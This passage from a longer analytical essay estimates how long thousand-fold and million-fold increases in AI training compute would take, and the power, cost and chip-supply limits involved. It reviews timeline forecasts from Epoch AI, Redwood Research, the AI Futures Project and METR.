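They support Pachocki's proposal anyway. They think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good, and that a lasting or gradually rising limit may never produce a jump. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining methods, so that fewer unused improvements accumulate. Such a restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on finished models, because an inspector would have to recognize a promising idea in a small experiment.

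## What a thousand-fold or million-fold scale-up implies for timelines

If no pause or limit changes when developers use their hardware, the timing of much more powerful AI depends on how much more compute it needs, if any, and how fast compute grows. Nobody knows how much it needs, but if it were a thousand or a million times as much as today, a short calculation can show roughly how much time, electricity and money that would take.

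### A thousand times what?

A thousand-fold increase could apply to the largest training run, one company's hardware, or all the AI hardware in the world. The largest run on record, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run a thousand times as large would use about 5 × 10²⁹. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had hardware equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and the world had about 20 million.

A company's hardware cannot keep growing faster than the world's total forever. If OpenAI's hardware and the world's AI compute both kept growing at their present rates, OpenAI would have a thousand times as much hardware in five years as it has now, and its share of the world's AI compute would have risen from under a tenth to almost three-quarters. Within another year it would need more than the world had. A company can therefore get part of its first thousand-fold increase by outbidding others, but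 it could not get part of a second that way.

Training runs have more room to grow, because developers use only part of their hardware for any one run. A gigawatt of current chips running for 100 days could do about 18 times as much computation as xAI used for Grok 4. If training computation grows fourfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes about two years. The training overhang could therefore bring a thousand-fold larger run forward by about two years, but only once.

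### How long each multiple takes

If compute grows at a constant rate,

years = log(multiple) / log(yearly growth)

A million is a thousand times a thousand, so a million-fold increase takes exactly twice as long as a thousand-fold one.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, projects that training compute will grow about 3.5-fold a year. This is because spending grows about 2.6-fold and each dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation as the year before. The post estimates that methods improve about 4.5-fold a year, above the usual estimate of threefold, because it includes gains from reinforcement learning and better data. Multiplying the growth in training compute by the improvement in methods gives a 16-fold annual rise in effective compute.

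| Yearly growth | What might grow at this rate | Years to a thousand-fold | Years to a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | The world's AI compute | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| 3.5-fold | Training compute, according to Redwood Research | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's hardware, or the largest training runs | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 12-fold | Effective compute, with 4-fold hardware and 3-fold methods | 2.8 | 5.6 |
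| 16-fold | Effective compute, according to Redwood Research | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The short times for effective compute can be misleading, because multiplying the two rates treats them as independent. If some methods help more in bigger runs, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then part of the threefold gain from methods depends on hardware growth. In Forethought's comparison, a developer that never enlarged its training runs gained only about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, better methods alone would take almost 11 years to raise effective compute a thousand-fold, compared with 6.3 years at threefold a year.

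The growth rate may not stay constant either. If lead times lengthen as Epoch AI expects, the first tenfold increase might take two years and each one after it a year longer than the last. A thousand-fold increase would then take nine years and a million-fold increase 27, compared with six and 12 if every tenfold increase took two years.

### Power and cost

With the same chips and methods, a thousand times the compute of a one-gigawatt cluster would take a terawatt of power. The world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average, so one developer would use more than a quarter of all electricity. A million times the compute would take nearly 300 times what the world generates.

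A gigawatt of chips and buildings costs around $45 billion. A thousand gigawatts would cost $45 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual economic output. Epoch AI warns that the price could be higher, since expanding the supply chain that quickly would add costs.

No developer would attempt this with today's chips. Performance per watt rose about 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, and Redwood Research estimates that performance per dollar rises about 1.35-fold a year. Better methods reduce the hardware a developer needs much further. For a developer starting from a one-gigawatt cluster, these rates give the following totals.

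| Target | Years | Power in gigawatts | Cost of chips and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the compute, with today's chips | – | 1,000 | $45 trillion |
| 1,000 times the physical compute, at 4-fold a year | 5.0 | 290 | $10 trillion |
| 1,000 times the effective compute, at 12-fold a year | 2.8 | 24 | $0.9 trillion |
| 1 million times the compute, with today's chips | – | 1,000,000 | $45,000 trillion |
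| 1 million times the physical compute, at 4-fold a year | 10.0 | 85,000 | $2,300 trillion |
| 1 million times the effective compute, at 12-fold a year | 5.6 | 560 | $19 trillion |

A thousand-fold rise in effective compute looks feasible, with a factor of 21 coming from better methods, two from better chips, and 24 from more power. By Dylan Patel's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have 24 gigawatts in total during 2028 if they keep their share of new capacity. Connecting all of it for one training run would be harder.

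Whether they could pay for it depends on their revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026. The $0.9 trillion cluster would cost almost nine times that. But their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If it tripled twice more, a single year's revenue would cover the cluster. You and Bye note that a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even doubles it in a year, so two more triplings are not assured.

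Spending the $10 trillion needed for a thousand-fold rise in physical compute is much harder to imagine. Epoch AI mentions a result from the economic model GATE that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI right now, but calls it dubious.

Chip factory capacity is another limit. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that AI chips took up about 15% of it. If factories made only AI chips, they could produce less than seven times as many, which is under three doublings. Further growth would need better chips or new factories. Because of this and limits on investment, Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow around 2029.

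A million-fold rise in effective compute does not look feasible at a rate of 12-fold per year. The rise would take less than six years, and by then one developer would have to use more electricity than the United States generated in 2023. Either methods and chips would have to improve much faster than they have, or the increase would take longer.

### What earlier multiples bought

The last thousand-fold increase took about as long as the formula predicts. Training compute rose roughly 1,600-fold in a little over five years, from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Starting from GPT-2 in 2019 gives a larger multiple, although GPT-2 was far from the largest training run of its day. Transformer points out that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would equal about a million GPT-2 runs.

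| Model | Release | Training compute in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 10²¹ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500,000 |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | Up to about 6 × 10²⁶, judging by its power use | Up to 600,000 |
| Most other Claude models | 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | At most 100,000 |

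Training compute grew 20,000-fold from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text, to GPT-4, which could solve fairly sophisticated problems. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that another increase of about that size, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, might bring an equally drastic advance. But methods and data also improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so the whole advance cannot be attributed to compute.

The effect of the 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is harder to see. Transformer reports that people did not find Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," and thought xAI had tried to force a result with money.

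Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most five times as much training compute as GPT-4, although three years of fourfold annual growth would have allowed 64 times. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a page of posts on LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not simply move the missing compute to a later stage of training. A reader replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the figure covers only "most" models. Even so, some of the models within the fivefold limit advanced the frontier.

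A year earlier, Redwood Research had similarly judged that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and 2025 methods would not be much worse than o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The size of the final training run has therefore been a poor guide to a model's capabilities since 2023. It leaves out the rapidly growing amount of hardware used for the experiments that produced those methods.

The formula also explains why OpenAI could not keep making each numbered GPT a hundred times larger than the last. A hundredfold increase every two years requires tenfold growth a year, which Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer was unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years would require almost fivefold growth a year, which he thought might be feasible. In 2025, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. He expected the first pretraining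 run of that size in 2027.

### Forecasts that start from compute

Older forecasts estimated when powerful AI would arrive by comparing the compute it would require with the compute developers would have. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* first estimates how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It then projects spending, hardware prices and progress in methods, and calculates the probability that developers will have enough effective compute by each year.

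In a 2021 LessWrong post called *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built with the methods of 2020 if their computers had suddenly become a trillion times as powerful. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) His ideas included a gigantic language model and a simulation of evolution, and he thought it very likely that at least one such project would produce transformative AI. If so, transformative AI requires less than a trillion-fold increase in compute, and developers have a good chance of reaching the necessary level before compute has grown that much. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year from 2020, it would have risen a trillion-fold by 2031.

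Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's forecasting model also relies on effective compute. In the model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and better methods add more each year. The forecasters then estimate the score needed for an "automated coder," which they define as AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

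By August the group had found a way to estimate that level from how much AI speeds up engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the speedup in August was only 1.04-fold, roughly the lowest value he thought possible, the date would be in 2030.

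Hardware affects the full model in two ways. Growth in compute directly raises effective compute, and since August the model has also simulated the leading developer's training runs. Better software makes AI more capable only after the developer trains a new model with it, so fast research progress takes time to improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project says this change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

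Models with this many assumptions can give almost any date. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures model has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier as AI improves, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight parameters. The AI Futures Project recognized the problem and now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up engineers than to time horizons.

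Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their AI timelines much shorter in November. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

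The main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that under a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

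The Epoch Capabilities Index, an independent measure, also suggests that progress has sped up. In August, the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. By November, according to Stewart, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which that trend would not have reached until about the middle of 2027. But one model's score is noisy. Most of the extrapolations rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was mostly getting a late gain from reinforcement learning, most of these dates are too early.

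### What slower compute growth would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption about research, that its speed depends on experimental compute and hardly at all on labor. They use two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of methods, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The constant λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, methods improve at λ/β times the rate at which experimental compute grows. If training and experimental compute grow together,

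growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute alone. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. At that value, a thousand-fold larger training run with unchanged methods would lengthen time horizons only about 23-fold.

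The effect is much larger if experimental compute also rises a thousand-fold and researchers use it to find better methods. With an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, time horizons would grow about 450-fold. If models could previously complete half of one-hour tasks, they could then complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly three months of full-time work. Measured in doublings, about half of that gain would come from the larger training run and half from the better methods.

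Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if past growth continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need happens after the slowdown. If extra compute also helps less at larger scales, for which the data give weak evidence, the delay for even a one-week horizon would grow from two years to seven.

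These delays hold only if AI cannot speed up research much on fixed hardware. Even with human researchers included in the equations, halving compute growth would still slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But that calculation assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, so it is a poor guide to a company with a hundred thousand AI researchers. OpenAI's projections are also more than a year old, and Altman has since said that the company ordered too little compute.

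Time horizons have already stopped growing in strict proportion to compute. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that faster progress in 2024 and 2025 made models' horizons about ten times as long as the earlier trend would have. That gain equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate, though companies' compute grew no faster than before. Redwood Research adds that AI progress might not slow until two or three years after compute growth does. If compute growth slowed in 2029, the effect might not appear in new models until 2031 or later.

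### If existing hardware is enough

If powerful AI needs no scale-up, when it arrives depends on when somebody finds the right method. A developer could then train the model on an existing cluster within three or four months, so powerful AI might arrive less than a year after the discovery. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 come close to this case, because a developer's hardware can grow only about fourfold in a year.

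*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the startup Magic, shows how much a better method might add. It reports that Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The run cost around $500,000 and took about half as much compute as GPT-3. The saving was 45- to 48-fold on private code and research papers, and 127-fold on math problems. Magic then used ten times as much compute to train a model that predicted text better than any open base model.

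If the same 50-fold saving held for a run on a one-gigawatt cluster, and xAI's methods were about as efficient as DeepSeek's, that run would have about 900 times the effective compute of Grok 4's training without requiring a new data center. But Magic compared itself with open models, and the leading American developers may already have many of the same improvements. Magic's largest run was also thousands of times smaller than a gigawatt cluster could support, and lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model.

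The timeline in this case has no upper limit. If the missing idea is hard to find, finding it could take decades, and hardware growth cannot be used to predict how long.

### If it takes a thousand times more

If computing power from hardware grew fourfold a year and better methods made it three times as effective each year, a thousand-fold rise in effective compute from the end of 2026 would take until late 2029. If the yearly gains were 2.6-fold from hardware and 1.9-fold from methods, it would take until early 2031.

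A training run with a thousand times the physical compute of Grok 4's would need about 55 times as much computing power as one gigawatt provides today, for 100 days. A developer that starts with a one-gigawatt cluster could have that much by late 2029 if its computing power grows fourfold a year, or by early 2031 if it grows 2.6-fold. This starting point includes hardware that developers have not been using for large runs. Without that head start, fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would lead to a run of that size in mid-2030.

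If the world's total hardware has to grow a thousand-fold, perhaps because very many copies have to do research together, the date moves to 2033 at the current rate. If each successive tenfold increase took a year longer, it would be about 2035.

Altman's claim matters most in this case, because slower construction would directly delay powerful AI. *METR Time Horizons* describes the risk of falling just short of the compute needed for AGI. Some people inside AI companies expected AGI either during the rapid scale-up of the 2020s or much later, because continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If a few hundred times more compute were not quite enough, developers might need many more years of gradual improvements in chips and methods to make up the difference.

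### If it takes a million times more

At the 12-fold rate, effective compute would rise a million-fold by the middle of 2032, but only if one developer could get 560 gigawatts. If it could get only 50 gigawatts, about ten times what OpenAI should have at the end of 2026, better chips and methods would have to supply a factor of 20,000. That would take until about 2034 if methods improved threefold a year, and until about 2038 if they improved 1.9-fold.

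If performance per watt keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, a cluster with a million times the physical compute of today's one-gigawatt cluster would still need about 2,700 gigawatts in 2050, roughly three-quarters of the electricity the world now generates. If powerful AI requires this much hardware, it is unlikely to arrive before the middle of the century on present trends.

AI itself could break that trend. If the first thousand-fold increase produced systems that could design better chips and run factories and power plants, the second might take much less time. Altman's plan for robot-built data centers depends on this. But most people would already call those systems powerful AI, so powerful AI would have arrived after a thousand-fold increase rather than a million-fold one.
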